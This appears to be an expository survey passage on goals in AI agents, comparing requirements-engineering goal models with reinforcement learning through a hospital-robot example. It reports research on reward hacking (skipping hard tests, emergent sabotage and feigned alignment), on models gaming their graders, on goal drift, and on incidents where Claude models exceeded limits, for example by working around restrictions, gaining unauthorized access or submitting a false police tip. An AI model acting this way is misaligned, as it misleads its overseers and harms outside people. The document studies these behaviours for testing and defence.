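Langosco and colleagues also distinguished this fault from a loss of competence, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to agents that set their own targets. A robot that wanders around when the ward moves can no longer carry out its task, whereas one that drives briskly to cell 5 is as capable as ever but has the wrong destination.

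*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates the two by scoring each policy twice, once for the true goal and once for the "proxy", the unintended goal that also worked in training. The scores come from 256 "distinguishing" levels, where the goals require different behaviour. A low true score with a high proxy score indicates a competent agent with the wrong goal. For the robot, the proxy score could be how often it finishes at the right-hand end with the medicine.

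Minimax regret is a training objective that minimizes the agent's largest regret across levels. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. Suppose that one training attempt in 1,000 has the medicine in cell 5 and the ward in cell 2. The best policy needs five moves there and earns $0.9^4$, or 0.66, while the go-right policy earns nothing. Averaged over all attempts, the fault lowers the return by only 0.0007, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But the largest regret is 0.66, so minimax regret training would concentrate on this layout.

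Earlier training can also leave an agent with unintended goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to find one object each in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to find a further object, producing 96 more agents. To measure what the agents had learned to pursue, they placed each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

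The agents tended to approach objects that resembled their training goal, more often in shape than in colour. Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned much less about the second goal's new features. A hospital that retrains a warehouse robot should therefore check whether the robot still heads for things that look like a loading bay, its earlier goal.

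### When the reward is at fault

A faulty reward can lead to reward hacking. For example, a language model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can mark the difficult tests to be skipped. A tester can detect this by running the skipped tests.

Learning to hack rewards can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes an account of a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack rewards, then trained it on real programming environments. When the model learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with bad actors, sabotage research and pretend to share its trainers' aims.

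Further training on human feedback only partly corrected this. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then seemed aligned in chat but was still misaligned when programming, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

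A model can also learn to seek the approval of its evaluator, the program or model that assigns the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the honest answers are the ones it would approve, so more accurate evaluation cannot rule out this fault.

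To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described graders who reward a feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, and developers who want the opposite. The other copy got the reverse. The measure is

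$$\text{Grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference, $D$ is the developers', and $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has the feature. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Both copies trained on documents about the feature, so familiarity with it should not produce a gap.

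The gap tended to grow across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. The researchers also set up tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. Whether the version from late in training kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

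To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its gap for one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Since even an ordinary model can have a gap of 33 points, the measure is better for comparing models than for ruling out reward hacking in any one of them.

Researchers can test human investigators similarly by giving them a model with a known fault. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version on which others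 can try their own methods.

### Drifting goals and broken limits

A language-model agent can start with the right goal and lose it during a long task. Arike and colleagues studied this "goal drift" in a *Technical Report* (2025), using an environment where different objectives required mutually exclusive actions, so any drift was visible in the agent's actions. Over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), every agent they tested tended to drift more when the task required it to adapt and when it was pressured to change its goal. One apparent cause was that agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the context as a task went on.

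*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models resist direct pressure better than earlier ones. In a simulated stock market, agents told to maximise a hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal. But when their context contained the log of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted in the same direction. A hospital that replaces its scheduling agent with a better model should therefore test the new agent with the old one's log in its context.

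Other agents pursue their assigned task but exceed its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of action by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

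Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the police while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages, as it had been told to do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. This looks mainly like a fault in the stated goal, which lacked an Avoid goal for forms, although the rule against destructive submissions arguably covered a false police tip.

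The link-shortening case is different because the limit already existed. Training may have rewarded finished tasks without penalising workarounds, which would be a fault in the reward. Or the reward may have penalised only the workarounds that came up in training, and the model learned to avoid just those. The behaviour alone doesn't show which happened, so someone would have to check how the training reward scored similar actions.

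Incident reports rarely include enough information to calculate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is an exception. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This figure does not apply to ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases.

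Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts. It found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. Each time, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet. Part of the problem was therefore a false assumption about the environment, like the train controller's reliance on its speedometer.

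In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Judging the first claim requires a way to decide when behaviour is evidence of a coherent goal.

### Whether behaviour reveals a goal

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of events a robot produced and 0 to every other sequence, the robot maximises it perfectly. The same construction works for a falling stone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this argument to show that describing a system as a utility maximiser does not, by itself, establish whether it pursues a goal in the ordinary sense.

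Stricter criteria require that attributing a goal to a system help predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when this predicts its behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned a similar idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They compared two explanations of a path through a simple environment: a "device" that maps past observations to actions, and an "agent" that pursues a goal. Simpler explanations started with a higher probability. The calculation classified running in circles as device-like and going straight to a particular zone as agent-like.

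Another criterion is flexibility. Psychologists distinguish habits, which persist when circumstances change, from goal-directed behaviour, which adapts. To find out which the go-right robot has, a tester can block cell 4 with a bed and open a detour that begins to the left. If the robot knows how to use detours and takes this one to cell 5, its goal is probably the right-hand end. If it keeps trying to go right, it has only a habit.

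Brown and Young tested whether their agents' choices were consistent. They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{score}(A) - \mathrm{score}(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. If a cross scores 2, a ring 1 and a diamond 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time, the ring over the diamond 73% of the time, and the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. An agent that usually chose the diamond over the cross would not fit any such scores.

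Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, although nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together. This accuracy does not show that an agent plans ahead, since a simple attraction to certain shapes could also produce consistent choices.

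### Treating failures as obstacles

Requirements engineers have an advantage in this kind of testing because they write down the goal separately from the reward. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use this in REAL, a method for systems that include machine learning. The engineer writes a grammar of possible situations, and a search program combines people, surroundings and behaviours into simulated scenarios. A scenario $\theta$ counts as a valid failure if

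$$D(\theta), S \not\models R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi_{\mathrm{valid}}(D(\theta)) = \mathit{true}$$

$D(\theta)$ describes the surroundings, $S$ the system and $R$ the requirements. $\Phi_{\mathrm{valid}}$ is true if the system is supposed to handle the scenario. The engineer groups similar failures into KAOS obstacles, then changes the training data, the learned model, the rest of the system or the requirements.

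Bennaceur and colleagues tried REAL on a simulated car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian. The car consistently failed to brake for children, so they recorded small apparent size as an obstacle. Low contrast and fog were others. These are failures of competence rather than of goals, since the detector did not recognise the children. The attempted repairs had mixed results:

| Repair | Result |
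|---|---|
| A larger detection model | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Training on 50 labelled failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

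Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger model taking 1.6 milliseconds longer to process each image. A car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time, so another cause seems more likely. The improvement from gentle braking is large but imprecisely measured, because two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate from about 1% to 26%.

REAL also lets engineers make a failed requirement hold again without changing the car, for example by deciding that fog is outside its intended conditions. People affected by such a decision should have a say in it, but none took part in the study. Bennaceur and colleagues also did not compare REAL with another process, so their results show that obstacles are a workable way to organise repairs, but not that using them leads to better repairs.

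Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, want engineers to decide before deployment when an agent may act alone, when it must switch to a safer option, and when it must hand over to a person. Their "regret" score is

$$\mathrm{DRI} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(n)\, S}{T}\right), \qquad P(n) = 0.1\, e^{0.15 n}$$

In an example set in a care home, $n$ is the number of recent prompts from the agent, $S$ measures how slowly and reluctantly the resident responds, and $T$ is an estimate of the resident's trust. If a resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected five, $S$ is 1.58. After five prompts, with trust down to 0.6, the score is 0.56, just below the threshold of 0.6 for switching to a safer option.

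In 100 simulated runs with invented interaction data, the system never failed silently when a sensor froze, whereas a version that relied on the sensor alone did so in 96% of runs. This result was almost inevitable, because the test disabled the only signal that the simpler version used.

Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the score to recorded runs of 208 harmful tasks from a benchmark called AgentHarm. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of the tasks without the score. Adding the score raised the share refused or blocked to 90.9%, or 14 more tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the share rose from 95.5% to 100%. For five other models, which had refused fewer than 7% of the tasks, it changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that the method can strengthen a model's safety training but not replace it.

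Even the two improvements are weak evidence. The study did not measure how many harmless tasks the score would block. In place of a resident's response time, the formula used a severity number for each type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. If the other parts of $S$ are zero, a cybercrime task crosses the threshold at the second tool call and a copyright task at about the seventh, whatever those calls do. The severity number also depends on a label for the type of harm, which a deployed agent would not receive.

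### A test procedure for the hospital robot

The hospital can start by listing everything that was constant in training. Perhaps the ward was always the rightmost cell, always had a blue door and was always the brightest room. The hospital should then test the robot in new layouts that separate the ward from each of these features. If the blue door moves along with the ward, a robot that learned to look for blue doors will still pass. If the developers respond to a failure by adding the new layouts to training, they need different layouts for the next test.

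The tester should also score each subgoal separately, along with any suspected proxy. These invented figures show how three robots might do with the medicine in cell 5 and the ward in cell 2:

| Measure | Intended goal | Go right when carrying | Loss of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine loaded | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Robot brakes near people | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Medicine in the ward at the end | 100% | 0% | 10% |
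| Robot at the right-hand end with the medicine aboard at the end | 0% | 100% | 15% |

The go-right robot does everything well except finish in the right place. A weighted total would make it look mostly successful, just as the parking rover's total could make a collision look worthwhile.

The hospital should test the robot under every obstacle in its goal model, such as a bed in the corridor, a low battery, the wrong medicine on the shelf, a closed door or a cancelled order. Ordinary trials may not include the rarer ones. To show with 95% confidence that the robot responds correctly at least 95% of the time under one obstacle, the hospital needs 59 runs without a failure, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Five obstacles would need 295 runs. That is easy in a simulator but slow in a corridor, so the hospital could simulate most of the runs and repeat a sample on the real robot.

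For a language-model agent that schedules the deliveries, the list should also include a very long log, a log from an agent that had drifted from its goal, and a tool restriction that makes the task impossible. In the last case, the agent should report that the delivery can't go ahead. If it completes the delivery anyway, it has found a way around the restriction.

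## Where goal modelling and reinforcement learning overlap and diverge

The hospital's test plan takes its obstacles from a goal model and its changed layouts from research on learned policies. The two work together because many of their concepts correspond, but none of the correspondences is exact:

| Goal modelling | Reinforcement learning | In common | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
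| Leaf goal | Goal region | A test of success for one agent | A leaf goal can cover a whole course of events and applies to every order, while a region describes one moment of one attempt |
| Maintain goal | Goal occupancy | A condition that should keep holding | A single lapse violates the goal but hardly lowers the occupancy |
| AND/OR refinement | Subgoal hierarchy | A large goal split into smaller ones | Subgoals in a refinement must guarantee the parent goal, while learned subgoals only have to help |
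| Softgoal | Reward term | Satisfaction by degree | A reward term needs a weight, while a softgoal can do without one |
| Responsible agent | Policy | Some way of getting the goal achieved | A responsible agent can be a person with other things to do, while a policy is a rule for choosing actions |

The second row can mislead a tester. If the robot must keep medicine cold for 1,000 steps and fails for ten of them, its occupancy is 99%, but the medicine may be ruined.

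The choices in the third row are made at different times. The options in a KAOS OR-refinement are different systems, and the hospital picks one before anyone builds it, whereas a finished Goal Net agent contains all the branches and picks one while it runs.

In the last row, the difference is clearest when someone other than the robot changes their behaviour. If the pharmacist starts preparing orders in batches, the goal model shows whom to talk to, while the learner detects only that the medicine arrives later.

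### Different purposes

The goals in an i* diagram belong to particular actors, while an MDP has one reward function and no record of whose wishes it represents. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a designer, Alice, from a learner, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is, then writes a reward function to get Bob to do it. Goal modelling is mostly about deciding the task, while reinforcement learning usually starts with writing the reward function.

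Goal modellers disagree about whether to model an AI system as an actor, as they would a person. *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop panel about goal-oriented requirements engineering (GORE). The modelling language i* uses the same kind of actor for people and machines, so analysts can put off deciding which of them should do a job. But the panel also warned that people easily credit AI systems with reasoning they lack, and that it may be safer to model these systems as tools.

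A goal model also records reasons, so an engineer who replaces the robot's distance sensor can look up what the braking rule has to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving near people works the same way whether the hospital is worried about injuries or complaints, so the engineer can't tell the reason from the penalty's value alone.

The two traditions also make different assumptions about the environment. A KAOS analyst writes down facts about the hospital and relies on them in proofs. A reinforcement learner can start without knowing the transition probabilities, but someone has already chosen its states. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that this choice should follow from the goal. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish routes that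 pass a café from those that don't. The corridor robot's load became part of its state for the same reason.

The designer still has to study the building, even if the robot will learn it for itself. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

Finally, requirements engineers look for proof that the goals follow from the assumptions and check that people agree the goals are right, while reinforcement learning researchers measure a success rate. A robot can score 98% on a goal nobody wants, and a valid proof can assume that a broken sensor works. Breaux and colleagues add that standard accuracy measures suit generated text poorly because users often leave their goals unstated. For example, an AI travel plan may omit the time needed to get between destinations, and the traveller may notice only on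 the trip.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If this is true, a designer can in principle turn any goal model into a reward function. Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, and proved that such rewards can't always separate a set of acceptable policies from the rest.

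An example with two states and two actions shows why. The robot moves between two rooms and must either sound a chime or flash a light in each. Its choice of signal doesn't affect where it goes next. The staff want to tell the rooms apart, so the robot should use a different signal in each, but they don't mind which room gets the chime. If CL means "chime in room 1, light in room 2", and so on, then CL and LC are acceptable, while CC and LL are not.

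Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the expected discounted numbers of visits to the two rooms. They are the same for every policy because the signals don't affect the robot's movements. The four values are therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(CL) &= d_1\, r(1,C) + d_2\, r(2,L) \\
V(LC) &= d_1\, r(1,L) + d_2\, r(2,C) \\
V(CC) &= d_1\, r(1,C) + d_2\, r(2,C) \\
V(LL) &= d_1\, r(1,L) + d_2\, r(2,L)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

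$$V(CL) + V(LC) = V(CC) + V(LL)$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. The same proof works if the reward also depends on the next room, with the average reward over the next rooms replacing $r$.

For example, suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 5, and the robot earns 1 for a chime in room 1 or a light in room 2. CL is then worth 10, and the two unacceptable policies are worth 5 each. LC is worth 0, even though the staff like it just as much as CL.

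The hospital could avoid the problem by choosing CL itself. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can express a chosen policy by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the right behaviour, which defeats much of the purpose of learning.

A better solution is to give the robot a memory of its last signal, so that the reward can depend on whether the next one differs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines and LTL can express this kind of ranking. But when the policies and the environment are deterministic, an LTL formula can only sort policies into two groups, so it can't rank a good, a mediocre and a bad one.

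Such cases also arise outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in almost every setting some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. For a known finite environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

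### When preferences fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a goal by the policies that satisfy it, because this leaves an intelligent agent little to work out. They define a goal as a preference between outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over histories of observations and actions. $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)B$ is a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. A Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

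| Axiom | Requirement | A hospital goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | Prompt deliveries and few interruptions both matter, and nobody has ranked them |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | The staff decide by majority vote, and the votes go round in a circle |
| Independence | For $0 < p < 1$, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$ | Deliver as fast as possible with an average accident risk of at most 1% |
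| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ is exactly as good as $B$ | Any risk of injury is worse than any delay |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | An earlier step can shrink a preference between two futures but can't reverse it | Use a different signal in each room |

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic axioms of rational choice. The fifth is new. For any step $t$ and outcomes $A$ and $B$, with $t \cdot A$ meaning "$t$, then $A$", it requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, the same for every $A$ and $B$, such that

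$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". With a utility function $u$, which the first four axioms guarantee, this is easier to read:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

The two signals break this rule. In room 2, a light is better than a chime if room 1 had a chime, but worse if room 1 had a light. Multiplying the same difference by two non-negative numbers can't give one positive and one negative result.

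If all five axioms hold, there is a reward $r(t)$ for each step such that the utility of a history $h$ with one more step at the front is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Because the discount can vary from step to step, the theorem covers tasks that end, tasks with ordinary discounting, and tasks that go on forever and are scored by average reward.

The first four axioms alone also guarantee a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. A designer can also satisfy the fifth axiom by basing the reward on more than the robot observes, such as a record of its earlier signals. A reward machine does this with a small, fixed amount of memory. On this account, the reward hypothesis is true of only some goals, and the axioms determine which.

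### Safety limits and unranked goals

Some safety rules break the third axiom. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that saves ten minutes with a 2% risk of an accident, or a slow route that saves four minutes with no risk. If the average risk must not exceed 1%, the slow route is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot makes the trip or stays on its charger. The fast route then saves five minutes on average with a 1% risk, and the slow route saves two with no risk. The fast route is within the limit and becomes the better choice, although the coin toss doesn't change either route. The required probabilities in a KAOS risk analysis can break the axiom in the same way, because they also set a threshold for an average.

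A stricter rule, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe outcome, breaks continuity instead. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study this rule in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Representing such preferences requires an ordered list of numbers rather than a single number, so the agent compares options by safety first and considers speed only if they tie. The paper shows that the best policies under such a list keep many useful properties of ordinary ones, whereas policies under a limit on average risk do not.

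A large penalty can reproduce this ordering in one known building. If the smallest difference in risk between two routes is one in a million, and speed is worth at most 10 points, a penalty above 10 million points always puts safety first. In a building with smaller differences in risk, the same penalty could put speed first.

Putting safety first will also keep the robot on its charger forever if every trip carries some risk and staying there carries none. The ordering works better for "deliver if at all possible, and then as fast as possible". A robot with this goal would always take a slow but certain route over a fast and risky one, which discounting does not guarantee. Separate rewards can also express the two signals, with one counting chimes, another counting lights, and a policy being acceptable when both totals are above zero. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*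 (2023) proves that some such combination of rewards exists for any set of deterministic policies.

Goal models violate the completeness axiom more often than any other, and they do so by design. An i* diagram can show that the pharmacist's and the nurse's wishes conflict without ranking them. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single reward rules out goals whose parts can't be compared or traded off, so researchers should stay open to other ways of describing goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that evolution, as an open-ended process, is goal-directed in a way the reward hypothesis was never meant to cover.

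A missing ranking is useful information for the hospital while people are still negotiating, but the robot can't wait for them to finish. When it has to choose, it uses either weights that somebody has set or the programmer's default.

### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho compare goals with sentences, which have a form (their words and grammar) and a meaning. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the form and the preference between policies is the meaning. Doubling every reward changes the form but not the meaning, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. Potential-based shaping, which adds reward for progress, also preserves the best behaviour, but only because it subtracts that reward when the agent loses progress. Without this penalty, a runner rewarded for each improvement on the previous day's time would earn the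 most reward by alternating slow and fast days.

By this standard, a KAOS refinement usually changes the meaning of a goal, because the subgoals guarantee the parent goal but the parent goal can be met without them. For example, "the robot loads the medicine and takes it to the ward" achieves "the medicine reaches the ward" but rules out a porter carrying it there. That is acceptable if the hospital wants the robot to do the job, but the analyst should know that the refinement has narrowed the goal.

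Combining goals is harder than combining the sentences that state them. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat knows two paths to a big cheese, one that collects a blue cheese on the way and one that collects a pink cheese. The paths curve in opposite directions, so averaging them sends the rat straight to the big cheese and past the other two. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

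The same thing happens in the hospital corridor. From cell 3, the best policy for visiting cell 1 is to keep moving left, and the best policy for visiting cell 5 is to keep moving right. To visit both, the robot needs six moves, two to one end and four back to the other. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose between the two policies, it needs 24 moves on average. An AND-refinement therefore specifies which goals the robot must satisfy together, but it doesn't justify training a policy for each goal and blending them.

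### Goals as programs

A program can express goals more flexibly than a table of rewards or a finite machine. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, such as throwing balls into a bin. They translated 98 of these games by hand into a small programming language based on one that planners use. One section of each program describes what the player must do, using relations such as "in" and "on" and time words such as "then" and "until". Another section turns the result into a score. The program can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. Running it on a record of a player's actions produces the score.

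This form combines parts of both traditions, since its conditions resemble KAOS formulas and its score is a reward. A program can also count without a fixed maximum, so it could express the tray-returning goal that no reward machine can. But like a reward function, it doesn't record why anyone wants the goal or who else has to help achieve it.

People reused a small set of structures in their games. Five of the 126 structures accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, while half appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues then built a system to generate new games. It learned to distinguish the human games from randomly damaged copies, then searched for varied programs that it scored highly. In 892 ratings by 100 people, generated games of the same general type as a human one did not differ significantly from human games on any of seven qualities, including fun and creativity. Games of new types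 were harder to understand and less fun. Although their programs were correctly formed, some combined parts that made sense separately but didn't belong together, and one generated game multiplied its score by 0.4 for no apparent reason.

### What a capable policy reveals about its environment

A goal model includes explicit facts about the environment, while a learned policy only maps observations and goals to actions. This seems to be the sharpest contrast between the traditions, but it is only partly real. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a policy is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out the environment's transition probabilities.

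Their goals are sequences of subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, and "either-or" combinations of such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$ with a probability close enough to the best possible:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1 - \delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose the robot can repeatedly ride the faulty lift, which reaches the ward 10% of the time. A tester gives it this goal: "Either press button A and then take 50 rides of which at most $r$ reach the ward, or press button B and then take 50 rides of which more than $r$ do." The robot's first action commits it to one option. For $r = 4$, option A would succeed 43% of the time and B 57%, so a perfect agent presses B. For $r = 5$, A would succeed 62% of the time,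 so it presses A. The tester sees only the button presses, and from the switch at 5 estimates the probability as $5/50$, or 10%.

For an imperfect agent, the switch is less exact. The error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Fifty rides make a goal of depth 101, because each ride adds two subgoals and the button adds one. The error for the lift is then at most 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often. For a rare event that happens once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect agent's error can be 0.0045, over four times the event's probability. The agent may therefore have learned very little about the unusual obstacles that a goal model is meant to list.

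The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. A storeroom that the robot can never leave would violate the last condition. The agent must also see the full state and act deterministically. The theorem does not apply to agents that only aim for the next step, and Richens and colleagues proved that their policies reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

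In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed some goals completely, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act randomly, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. This limit can't be relaxed, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best one and reveal nothing. The agent also doesn't have to see the full state, and the result holds even for a robot that sees nothing. With no time limit, a robot that wanders at random will eventually complete its 50 rides, so only its first choice takes skill.

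Cifuentes also points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it may fail if speed matters. Many agents in the reinforcement learning literature receive goals as images, and nearly all discount later rewards. Most also pursue one region at a time, which is a goal of depth 1, and the bound gives no information at that depth. Policies that follow LTL formulas come closest to the theorem's setting, but LTL2Action's longest test tasks were only 15 deep. At that depth, even a perfect agent's model could be off by 0.19 on the probability of an event that happens half the time.

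The recovered model also contains less than a requirements engineer writes down. It gives the probability of each next state but not always the causes. If medicine and a shelf signal always appear together, the probabilities don't show which one depends on the other, and an analyst needs to know this to predict what happens when the sensor breaks. Richens and colleagues also make clear that the policy contains the next-state probabilities whether or not the agent uses them to plan.

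Still, the analyst's assumptions can be compared with what the robot has learned. In the hospital's goal model, the analyst assumes that a nurse will open the ward door while the robot waits. If the robot's policy is capable enough, a tester could use the same kind of either-or goal to find the probability it has learned for the door opening at each step. If that probability is far lower than the analyst assumed, either the robot trained in an unrealistic hospital or the analyst was too optimistic about the nurse.
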